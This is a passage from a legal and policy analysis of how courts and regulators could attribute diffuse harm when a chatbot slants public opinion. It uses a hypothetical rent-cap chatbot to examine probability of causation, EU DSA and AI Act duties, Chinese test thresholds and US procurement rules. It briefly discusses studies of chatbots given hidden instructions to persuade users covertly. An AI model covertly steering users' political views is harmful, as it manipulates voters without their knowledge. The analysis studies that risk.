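Suppose 50 of 100 users would oppose the cap without the chatbot and 51 oppose it with the chatbot, a difference as large as the one Kalla found for covert persuasion. If the chatbot converted one supporter and affected nobody else, it caused the view of one opponent in 51, or 2%. But if it turned 50 supporters into opponents and 49 opponents into supporters, there would still be 51 opponents, and the chatbot would have caused the views of 50 of them, or 98%.

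An experiment that records only final opinions can't distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot. A larger sample would measure the 50% and 51% more precisely, but the range would still be 2% to 98%. It narrows to 2% only if the chatbot pushes nobody the other way. That is a reasonable guess for a mild slant, although some people do react against an argument they dislike.

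| Hold the view without the chatbot | Hold it with the chatbot | Lowest probability of causation | Highest probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 3% | 67% | 100% |

A claimant must show a probability above 50% that the chatbot changed her mind. The lower bound on that probability exceeds 50% only if exposure more than doubles the share of people holding the view. A 21-point effect, as in Kalla's open conversation, gives a lower bound of only 30%. If half the public already holds a view, the share can't more than double, so a claimant could never prove her case from these figures alone, however persuasive the chatbot was.

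Causation is much easier to prove for a rare belief. If 1% of people wrongly believe that the date of a referendum has changed, and a chatbot raises this to 3% among its users, the chatbot probably caused the belief of any given user who holds it. Courts could therefore handle false claims about voting more easily than a slant on a question that already divides the country.

A low lower bound on the probability of causation doesn't clear the company either. Dawid and colleagues stress that when exposure less than doubles the risk, the probability of causation may still be above 50%. But the claimant hasn't shown that it is, so she loses if she has the burden of proof.

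*New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) explains how more information about people can narrow the range. Suppose half the users are tenants and half are landlords. The chatbot raises opposition from 10% to 12% among tenants and leaves it at 90% among landlords. The overall figures are still 50% and 51%. But at most 10 landlords in 100 could have changed from support to opposition, because only 10 would have supported the cap without the chatbot. Across both groups, the highest possible probability of causation falls from 98% to 22%. Asking people their opinion before the conversation would usually narrow the range further, since earlier opinions predict later ones well.

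Data on people who chose to use the product can also help. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) imagines a lawsuit over a patient's death. The manufacturer's experiment shows that its drug raises the death rate only slightly. When the court combines this result with records of patients who chose to take the drug, the probability that it caused the death is much higher than the experiment alone suggested. People who choose a drug may react to it differently from people who take it at a researcher's request. The same could be true of people who choose to ask a chatbot about rents.

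All these calculations are valid only if the claimant resembles the people in the data. A tenant who consulted the chatbot because she already had doubts about the cap may differ from them, and a court might have no way to find out.

### Statistical harm in other areas of law

Courts and legislators have found ways to deal with some of these difficulties. One is market-share liability, which the Supreme Court of California adopted in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The case concerned DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and many daughters could not find out which one had made the DES their mothers took. The court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its sales, unless it could prove that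 it had not made the DES that the plaintiff's mother took.

This worked because the companies sold essentially the same drug, and the main uncertainty was who had made the pills. With chatbots, a tenant's account history shows which one she used, but nobody knows whether it changed her mind. The products also differ. Suppose four chatbots each have a quarter of the market, and two are slanted against the cap, one is slanted in favour of it and one is balanced. Market-share liability would make the balanced chatbot's company pay a quarter of the damages. A fairer rule would multiply each company's usage by its chatbot's effect, but someone would first have to measure that effect.

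The large effect of smoking on lung cancer made tobacco cases easier to prove. Smokers are roughly 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer, which puts the lower bound on the probability of causation at 93% to 97%. Governments also sued over the cost of treating whole populations instead of relying on one smoker's case. In 2000 British Columbia passed a law that lets the government prove such costs with population statistics, without identifying individual patients, and divides the costs among companies by market share. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in 2005.

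A legislature could write a similar law for chatbots, which would remove the need to find a victim. But a case under that law would still lack a large effect and hospital bills. A government can add up what it spent on lung cancer, but it has no comparable expense for a one-point change in opinion about rents.

Climate scientists also attribute harm by comparing probabilities. They estimate the chance of an event such as a heatwave in today's climate (p₁) and in a simulated climate without human influence (p₀). They then attribute a fraction of the risk to people, using the same formula as the lower bound above, 1 − p₀/p₁. In 2004, Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen concluded that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a heatwave like Europe's in 2003.

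Lawyers have tried to divide such risks among companies. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE for a share of the cost of protecting his home from a glacial lake. The share was to match RWE's part of worldwide emissions, which was less than half a percent. A German appeal court dismissed the claim in 2025 because the danger to his house was too small, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share.

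Dividing responsibility for global warming by emissions makes sense because carbon dioxide mixes in the atmosphere, so a tonne from one power station warms the planet as much as a tonne from another. Responsibility for a change in opinion about rents can't be divided by counting chatbot conversations, because one chatbot's slant can cancel another's and conversations about recipes contribute nothing. Climate scientists also use physical laws to simulate the world without emissions, whereas simulations of opinion depend heavily on how much weight people are assumed to give each other's views.

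The social media trials of 2026 are a closer precedent because they concern the design of digital products. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict because Meta settled during it and Snap settled soon afterwards (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*).

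States won much larger sums. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) describes a ruling that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a mental health crisis among young people in New Mexico. The judge called this a public nuisance, a legal term for unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with 47 states later that month.

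| Claim against Meta | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman in Los Angeles (March) | $6 million, shared with YouTube | Negligence that harmed her |
| New Mexico, unfair practices (March) | $375 million | 75,000 violations of a state law |
| New Mexico, public nuisance (August) | $567 million and new safeguards | Contribution to a statewide crisis |
| 47 states (August) | $17 billion and new safeguards | Settlement, with no verdict |
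| New Mexico, privacy and hate speech (October) | $25 billion | Misleading Facebook's users |

Meta has said it will appeal the August and October rulings in New Mexico. The largest penalty did not depend on measuring a change in anyone's mental health, since the jury had found that Meta misled people about its practices. The settlements do not establish causation either, because a company may pay to avoid the risk and publicity of a trial.

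In Los Angeles, jurors could consider one person's history instead of relying only on population averages. A tenant who asked about rents twice would have far less evidence to give a jury. The nuisance ruling is more relevant because the state did not have to connect Meta with each child. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. The $567 million is the planned cost of the remedy, including $420 million for treatment, so it did not have to equal Meta's exact share of the harm.

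Lawsuits had focused on autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations, but the judge declined to restrict these features because Meta's competitors use them too and restricting Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage. A court would face the same difficulty if it found the same slant in every popular chatbot.

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the scientific premise of the verdicts, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its provider could not as easily say that the words were someone else's. But a court that penalised a provider for shifting opinion on a rent cap would be judging political speech much more directly than a court that objects to autoplay. Opposing a rent cap is also not plainly bad for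 a person in the way that depression is.

### What a provider's own experiment can attribute

A provider can avoid many of these problems by running a randomised comparison on its own users. Suppose the rent chatbot's provider randomly assigns people, when they first ask about the cap, to the current version or to one that alternates which side comes first. It later asks both groups whether they oppose the cap. Random assignment separates the effect of the order from the influence of newspapers, advertisements and rival chatbots. The provider is clearly responsible for that effect, because it chose the order or at least failed to correct it.

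If 51% of people with the current version oppose the cap, compared with 50% of the others, the slant adds about 20,000 opponents among the 2 million askers. The experiment can't identify them. Its results would be the same whether the chatbot turned 20,000 people against the cap and affected nobody else, or turned a million against it and 980,000 in favour, so the probability of causation could still be anywhere from 2% to 98%. But the result of a referendum depends on the net figure, which the experiment can estimate.

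Detecting a one-percentage-point difference in the share of opponents would take about 39,000 people per version, or roughly one asker in 25. The provider could attribute the effect to the order of the arguments only if the two versions were identical in every other way. If an update also made the answers longer, the provider could test each order at each length, four versions in all, and estimate the two effects separately.

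The result would still depend on circumstances, since a slant may matter more in a month when landlords advertise heavily. Spillovers between the two groups could also distort the estimate, as in any trial of individuals. And if several popular chatbots share a slant, each provider's experiment may show almost no effect, so the companies would have to change their chatbots together to measure the combined effect.

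A provider might also object that an experiment it ran to improve its product should not be used as evidence against it, because companies would then have a reason not to run such experiments. This is a serious objection to penalties that depend on voluntary research, but it also supports making the experiments compulsory.

Regulators already act on averages of this kind when the harm is clear. Dawid and colleagues describe the French case of Mediator, a diabetes drug that many people took to lose weight. A French health agency extrapolated from two studies and attributed about 500 deaths over thirty years to the drug. The authorities took it off the market before any court had decided whether it caused a particular plaintiff's heart disease. They did not need to know which patients had died because of it, but nobody disputed that the deaths were a harm. A regulator would not know who the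 20,000 new opponents of the rent cap were either, and would also have to explain why their change of mind was a harm.

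## What do existing laws require in place of measured harm?

None of the laws discussed here limits how far a chatbot may shift public opinion. Most require companies to look for risks, test what their systems write, or document how they built those systems. An authority can enforce these duties without estimating how much a system affects people. The table compares two EU laws, China's rules, and the rules for companies that sell to the US government.

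| Rule | Who must comply | What counts as a breach | Must the authority show an effect on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Failing to assess systemic risks diligently or to reduce them reasonably | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Failing to evaluate the model, or to assess and reduce systemic risks | No |
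| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone who supplies or professionally uses an AI system | Manipulating people into decisions that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to | Yes, including at least a likelihood of harm |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Skipping the security assessment or registration, or producing banned content | No |
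| US federal purchasing rules | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Breaking contract terms on truthfulness and neutrality | No |

### The duty to look for risks

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest services to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks in the EU, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The risks may come from a service's design, its algorithms or the way people use it. One category covers effects on civic discourse and elections, and others include illegal content, fundamental rights and public health. Companies must repeat the assessment every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

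The duty covers "foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so a company can't wait for proof of harm before acting. The European Board for Digital Services stresses that a systemic risk is enough to require countermeasures, even if no harm has occurred. Article 34 requires companies to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, but it sets no method for measuring either and no threshold for acceptable risk.

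Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a company has found, with particular regard for freedom of expression. Because measures must be proportionate, more restrictive ones need stronger evidence. The rent chatbot's provider could alternate which side of the argument comes first. This would take little work and remove no information, so even weak evidence of an effect might justify it. A regulator would need much better evidence to demand that the chatbot refuse all questions about rents, which would deprive 2 million people of answers.

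Under Article 37, an independent organisation must audit the company's compliance every year at the company's expense. If the auditor finds problems, the company has a month to report what it has done about them or explain why it has not followed the recommendations. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. It must show that the assessment or the countermeasures were inadequate, but it does not have to show that anyone changed their mind.

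These duties depend on the number of users, which is much easier to count than harm. Amazon challenged this approach in the EU's General Court and lost in November 2025. The court found that lawmakers had broad discretion and had made no manifest error in considering that platforms with more than 45 million users could pose systemic risks, according to a press release on the judgment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *DSA*, 2025). The court did not require evidence that Amazon's shop had harmed society.

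A user threshold can also exclude a service that matters a great deal in one country. With 20 million users in a single EU country, the rent chatbot's provider would need another 25 million in other member states before these duties applied, however close the referendum was.

### The first fine for a poor risk assessment

The Commission first penalised a company under the risk-assessment duty in May 2026, when it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products. It had also failed to examine properly how its recommendations and payments to influencers could spread these products.

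The Commission showed that Temu's own assessment was too optimistic without having to trace injuries to particular purchases. It used product tests by an independent organisation and data from customs and market authorities. The testing organisation bought products from Temu and found that a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained too much of certain chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child.

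A regulator could investigate the rent chatbot in a similar way, by asking about the cap 800 times, counting how often each side came first, and comparing the result with the provider's risk assessment. If the provider had never tested its own answers, the regulator would have a strong case that the assessment was not diligent.

The comparison with Temu is weaker once a company has done the tests. A laboratory test can show whether a baby's toy is illegal because the law limits the chemicals in it, but there is no legal limit on how often a chatbot may put the case against a rent cap first. If the provider reported the 55–45 split and called the risk low, the regulator would need some reason to call it higher, such as the results of an experiment on users.

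In addition to the fine, Temu had to submit a plan by 28 August 2026 for correcting its risk assessment, and it may face further penalties if it doesn't comply with the decision. A similar order for the rent chatbot could produce the missing measurements, even if it didn't immediately change the chatbot's answers.

### What companies have filed

Companies have published several rounds of DSA risk assessments. These could in principle contain the best available estimates of diffuse harm, but civil-society reviewers found little evidence of that kind in them.

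In March 2026 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed three rounds of risk assessment reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* concludes that the companies failed to explain what level of risk they considered acceptable, or what metrics and benchmarks they used to judge severity and likelihood. In most cases they also gave no relevant data on the scale of a risk or how well a countermeasure worked.

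TikTok, for example, rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining how it reached that rating. X sorted risks into three tiers but did not disclose the criteria for each. ECNL examined fundamental rights, not civic discourse, but a reader would need the same information to check a rating for either.

The figures that companies did publish often measured something narrower than what mattered. X reported that users had appealed about 2% of the labels it uses to restrict a post's reach, and that it had reversed 1% of the labels they appealed. It concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. Out of 10,000 labels, that would be about 200 appeals and two reversals. The appeals don't show whether the other 9,800 labels were correct.

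TikTok reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate, but it reinstated about 43% of the posts whose removal users had appealed. ECNL criticises the company for not discussing the difference. Both figures could be correct, because people are more likely to appeal when a decision is wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 decisions are mistaken. If users appeal 150 of the mistakes and 200 of the correct decisions, about 43% of the appeals will succeed even though 98% of the decisions were right. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, and ECNL notes that nobody outside the company knows how many of the appealed removals were automated.

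Liberties and EPD reviewed the coverage of civic discourse and elections in the second round of published reports. They graded Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X on a five-step scale from "very weak" to "very strong". No company did better than "limited", the middle grade, on any of the four criteria. Meta received "very weak" and the others "weak" on whether outsiders could judge the success of countermeasures. No company had compared the results of its measures with what would have happened without them, which is the comparison needed to estimate a treatment effect.

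Liberties and EPD also found that companies mostly blamed "bad actors", such as disinformation spreaders or foreign governments running fake accounts, and paid much less attention in their reports to their own design choices. A chatbot provider that did the same could search thoroughly for hostile campaigns and never find the rent chatbot's slant, because nobody is misusing the product.

These reviewers are campaign groups that want stricter enforcement, and their grades are judgements. However, anyone can check whether a report contains a threshold or a baseline, and both reviews found such information largely missing.

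Regulators share responsibility with the companies for the gaps. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, is supposed to describe best practices for reducing systemic risks. In its second report, published in July 2026, the Board drew on assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines but did not call any practice "best" or even "good". It warned that many companies may adopt a measure because it is cheap, not because it works. The Board explained that enforcement is still at an early stage and said future reports would use evidence from investigations and from researchers' access to company data.

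The Board's section on elections mostly lists risks such as false voting dates, baseless claims of fraud, harassment and foreign interference. It deliberately covers risks instead of harms that have occurred, so it doesn't estimate how many voters were affected.

The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend, among other things, that AI-generated answers about voting draw on reliable sources. The Commission has also said that following the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation may count as an appropriate countermeasure. Both are most useful against false or misleading information. The rent chatbot's answers are accurate, so its provider could follow both and still leave the slant in place.

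### Does the law cover ChatGPT's conversations?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had applied the Digital Services Act's strictest rules to a chatbot. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The company will then have to assess ChatGPT's effects on civic discourse and elections and act against any risks it finds.

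The Commission relied on the number of people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) reports an average of 159.1 million such users a month in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026, about a third more than the 120.4 million OpenAI had reported for the previous six months.

It is less clear whether the duties apply when ChatGPT answers without searching. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, but did not explain in its announcement what this means for the rest of the product. The Commission had still not published the full decision on 3 September, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026). MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers had asked the Commission whether search and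 conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

The answer matters because a chatbot may search the web for one question and not for the next. Suppose the rent chatbot searches in 46% of conversations, a share reported for ChatGPT's queries. Of the 2 million people who ask about the cap, 920,000 would get an answer based on a search, and the other 1,080,000 would get one from the model's training. Both sets of answers could have the same slant, but on the narrow reading the provider would have to assess only those based on a search. It could also reduce their number by making the model search less often.

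In *Between search and platform* (2026), Lorente and Gardhouse argue for the broad reading. They say that a model stores knowledge from much of the internet and retrieves it when someone asks a question, so it does the same job as a search engine, even offline. They also point out that ChatGPT stores what users type and lets them build and share customised versions, which makes it partly a platform. They conclude that OpenAI should assess the risks of both kinds of service.

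The main difficulty is the DSA's wording. A model that answers from its training doesn't search any website when it answers. The DSA also counts a search engine's users by whether they have seen information that it "indexed", so Lorente and Gardhouse have to argue that a model's internal knowledge is similar to an index. Their comparison is a good reason for lawmakers to cover answers from training as well as answers from web search, but it is less convincing as a reading of the current definition.

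Another argument relies only on Article 34, which covers risks from a service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that ChatGPT's chat could be a related system of its search, though they acknowledge that the question is open. This seems the stronger argument, because the same model writes both kinds of answer and any slant it has could affect both. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, which shows that part of a product can remain outside a designation.

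Tobias Mast, a legal scholar at Leibniz-HBI, considers the designation reasonable but notes that lawmakers designed the DSA for services that distribute other people's content. Because a chatbot writes its own, some provisions would fit it imperfectly even under the broad reading.

### The AI Act's duties for developers

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk" but defines it differently. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the models.

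The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Like the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, this threshold determines who must assess systemic risks, but it doesn't measure harm.

Article 55 requires the developers of such models to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

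The definition may not cover the rent chatbot's slant. A much smaller model could have the same tendency to put one side first, so the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. A regulator could reply that advanced models are more persuasive and reach more people, which makes the same slant more dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues' trials support the claim about persuasiveness, but only for models instructed to persuade.

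In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice on how developers can show that they comply with Article 55. Every signatory must assess four named risks, including "harmful manipulation", which the code describes as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The code especially emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

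Survey experiments are well suited to this task because the code covers what a model could enable someone to do. A developer could repeat the large persuasion trials with its own model. It could establish that the model has the capability without knowing how many users have persuasive conversations in ordinary life, though it would need some idea of that number to judge the risk.

The code also requires thresholds, but developers choose them. For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define measurable levels, based mainly on the model's capabilities, and explain which levels it considers acceptable. At least one level must be higher than any the model has reached. One company could set its limit for manipulation at a shift of 5 points in mean agreement and another at 15, provided each could justify its choice to the Commission's AI Office. Signatories must also send the office a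 report on each model's risks when they release it.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show in some other way that it complies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on manipulation.

The two EU laws overlap when a company builds its model into a large search engine. Recital 118, part of the AI Act's explanatory introduction, says that regulators should presume such a company has met the corresponding AI Act duties if the DSA's risk rules apply. The presumption fails if the model has significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. This makes the dispute over ChatGPT's chat function more important, because if the DSA covers only search, OpenAI may be unable to use the presumption for risks that arise in ordinary conversation.

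### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring proof of harm. It prohibits certain AI practices outright, including manipulation, and has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies have faced fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, since that August. To establish a breach of the manipulation ban, an authority has to show that:

- the system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones
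- these techniques aimed to distort people's behaviour materially, or had that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- people therefore took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken
- the decision caused significant harm to someone, or was reasonably likely to.

The rent chatbot would probably pass on the first point alone, because its answers are accurate and its slant is accidental. The Act's introduction says a company need not have intended the harm, but the technique must still be subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

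The covert chatbot in Kalla's field experiment is a harder case, because its hidden instructions look much more like a purposeful technique. But an authority would still have to argue that its one-point effect was a material distortion and that the change of opinion led to a decision, such as a vote.

The condition that people "would not have otherwise taken" the decision is a counterfactual. The Act mentions groups as well as individuals, so if courts accepted evidence about a group, an authority would not have to show that the chatbot changed any particular voter's mind. The words "reasonably likely" also allow the authority to act on experimental evidence before polling day.

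Significant harm would remain difficult to show. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types. Losing a referendum on rents might cost some tenants money but would save some landlords money. The loss of a fair vote is a societal harm in Smuha's sense, but the Act requires harm to a person or a group of persons. An authority could argue that all voters are such a group, though the ban seems better suited to a chatbot that tricks people out of their savings.

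The AI Act also has a category of "high-risk" systems, which includes AI intended to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. In May 2026 the EU's Parliament and governments agreed to postpone these rules until December 2027. The rules would not apply to the rent chatbot, because its provider doesn't intend it to influence votes.

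### China's tests and American contracts

China regulates influence on public opinion more directly. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A 2018 regulation applies this description to forums, chat rooms, livestreams and any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or could mobilise people to act. The regulation doesn't require evidence that a service has ever mobilised anyone.

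Unlike the EU laws, the Chinese system has numerical pass marks. Under a technical document from February 2024, providers must check a model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a list of questions it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

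These pass marks apply to the text a model produces, so a government can set precise limits without measuring any effect on readers. However, the limits depend on an official view of which answers are acceptable. The 2023 measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state. A chatbot could pass while considerably shifting opinion in the government's preferred direction, or fail for accurately reporting something the government wanted to suppress. The rent chatbot would probably pass unless rent caps were politically sensitive, because each of its answers is acceptable by itself.

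The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA's risk duties for chatbots, but the federal government sets conditions on the models it buys. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes neutral models as nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

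The White House budget office explained in December 2025 how agencies should apply the order, and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. Sellers must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its limits, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. If a seller breaks the terms and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for the cost of removing the model.

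An agency that buys a model can enforce its contract without knowing whether a slanted answer changed anyone's mind. But these procurement rules protect only the government's own use of the model. The same company can sell a slanted version to the public, so the public benefits only if the company uses one model for everyone.

The ban on building in partisan judgements also depends on intent. The rent chatbot's slant arose by accident, so its provider could say it had not intentionally encoded anything. That defence would be weaker if the provider had found the 55–45 split in its own tests and sold the model to an agency without correcting or disclosing the split.

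## Does weak measurement leave the decision to enforcers?

The DSA obliges large services to reduce their systemic risks, but lawmakers did not say how much risk is too much. Companies decide first, and the European Commission then decides whether their answer is good enough. Enforcer discretion is a regulator's freedom to decide what counts as harm, how much is too much and what companies must do about it. Better measurement would reduce some of that discretion, but much of it comes from disagreements about values.

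### Which choices could better data settle?

Suppose the rent chatbot's provider reports the 55–45 slant and calls the risk low. An official who reviews the report must make five choices.

| Choice | For the rent chatbot | What better data could settle | What would still depend on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the harm | Does a slant on rent caps damage "civic discourse"? | Very little | What a healthy debate is |
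| Choosing the measure | Average support, polarization or accurate beliefs? | Which measures are reliable | Which outcome matters most |
| Setting the threshold | A shift of half a point, one point or five? | What each limit would prevent and cost | How much is too much |
| Accepting the causal evidence | Is a survey experiment enough? | How large the effect is in ordinary use | How sure to be before acting |
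| Picking the remedy | Alternate the order, warn users or refuse to answer? | Which remedies work | How much lost information is acceptable |

Weak data give the official more discretion, even on the factual questions. If a trial estimates that support fell by between 0.3 and 1.7 points, the official could argue that the fall exceeded a limit of half a point or that it didn't. A trial with ten times as many participants could narrow the interval to about 0.8 to 1.2 points, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

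How sure the official should be also depends partly on values. If the slant does harm with probability p, the harm has size H, and a remedy that would prevent it costs C, then the remedy is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C / H.

If the harm (H) is 20 times the cost (C) of alternating the order of the arguments, a probability of harm (p) above 5% justifies alternating them. If refusing all questions about rents costs half as much as the harm, p has to exceed 50% to justify refusing. Research can change p, but people who care more about a fair vote will choose a larger H. Disagreement about H matters most when the evidence is weak, because a p close to 0 or 1 leads to the same decision for most values of C / H.

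### Did lawmakers delegate too much?

*Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (Palumbo, 2025) argues that the value choices raise a constitutional problem because EU law reserves political choices for the legislature (the European Parliament and the Council of national governments).

The principle, which lawyers call the Meroni doctrine, goes back to *Meroni v High Authority*, a 1958 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run a subsidy scheme for scrap metal. The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if judges can review their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate wide discretion to balance competing objectives, because that would transfer the institution's responsibility itself.

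Later cases show what lawmakers can delegate and what they must decide themselves. In 2014, the court let an EU agency keep its emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall), because the law set precise conditions for using it. In 2012, it annulled a Council decision that let border guards seize ships and apprehend people at sea. Those powers interfered with fundamental rights seriously enough that only the legislature could grant them, whether or not the guards ever used them. A related rule now in the treaties, Article 290, allows lawmakers to let the Commission supplement a law only on "non-essential" points.

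Palumbo gives three reasons why the systemic-risk duties in the DSA and the AI Act cross this line:

- Judges have no objective criteria for reviewing what counts as good civic discourse.
- Deciding which interests to protect, and how, is the main purpose of these duties and not a detail.
- Reducing a risk can mean restricting lawful speech, and companies decide when that is justified.

The Commission supervises these choices and can steer them, but it is part of the EU's executive. Palumbo therefore concludes that the duties leave companies and the Commission to make political choices that EU constitutional law does not permit them to make.

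The main objection is that lawmakers did make the decision when they listed the risks and required companies to respond proportionately, with regard for fundamental rights. Palumbo replies that these terms are too flexible to settle what a company must do. A company could label disinformation, show it to fewer people or leave it alone, and defend any of these as proportionate.

That reply is persuasive about civic discourse, but a court might still uphold the law. Palumbo acknowledges that the Court of Justice has never ruled on political discretion in risk regulation, and the court has accepted that laws on online platforms may need open-ended wording to keep up with changing circumstances. The court could also read the law more narrowly, as the legal scholar Martin Husovec has proposed, so that the Commission can't use the risk duties to demand new restrictions on particular kinds of lawful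 content. Palumbo thinks even neutral measures could interfere with free expression, though presumably less.

The point about lawful speech is also weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because the provider would remove the rent chatbot's slant by changing its own product's answers, without deleting anyone's posts. Palumbo notes that language models can still affect people's access to information, as search engines do. That would be a reasonable objection to making the chatbot refuse questions about rents, but hardly to alternating the order in which it gives the arguments.

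### Who defines the risk?

Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, argues that companies, officials and experts decide which problems to treat as risks according to their interests and political aims, so risks are not simply facts to be measured. Some have far more power to make these decisions than others. Calling a problem a risk can also make a conflict of values look like a technical matter for specialists. Because companies make the first assessment, Griffin expects the DSA's approach to favour them.

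Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA do not mention disinformation, for example, although the DSA's introduction does, according to *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*. Years of work by researchers, politicians, journalists and campaigners made disinformation one of the main systemic risks. Scientists still disagree about how common it is and whether it changes anyone's politics.

The definition also affects what people measure. A tenants' group might define the rent chatbot's risk as landlords' influence over a vote, and count how many tenants changed their minds. The provider might define it as misuse by hostile campaigns, and count fake accounts. The provider has the data and writes the report, so fake accounts are more likely to be counted. The chatbot's slant would then be poorly measured partly because the provider chose how to define the risk, and that weak measurement would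 in turn give the Commission more discretion.

People with political aims may still be right about a danger, so Griffin's argument doesn't show that any particular risk is imaginary. Having lawmakers write detailed rules wouldn't solve the problem either, because they have agendas too. Griffin acknowledges that governments can abuse prescriptive rules for online media.

### Flexible standards and precise rules

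Eder (2024) argues in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* that vague duties can be used without letting the state decide what people should say. In Eder's view, the Commission should run a "virtuous loop" in which companies publish their assessments, auditors and regulators review them, civil-society groups criticise them, and the companies have to respond. The standards become more specific over time. The Commission should not set the substantive standards itself, because guarantees of free expression bind it directly.

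For example, the rent chatbot's provider might call the risk low in its first report. A tenants' group could then ask the chatbot about the cap 800 times and publish the 55–45 split. In its next report, the provider would have to explain the split or start alternating the order, and no official would have to decide which side of the debate should come first.
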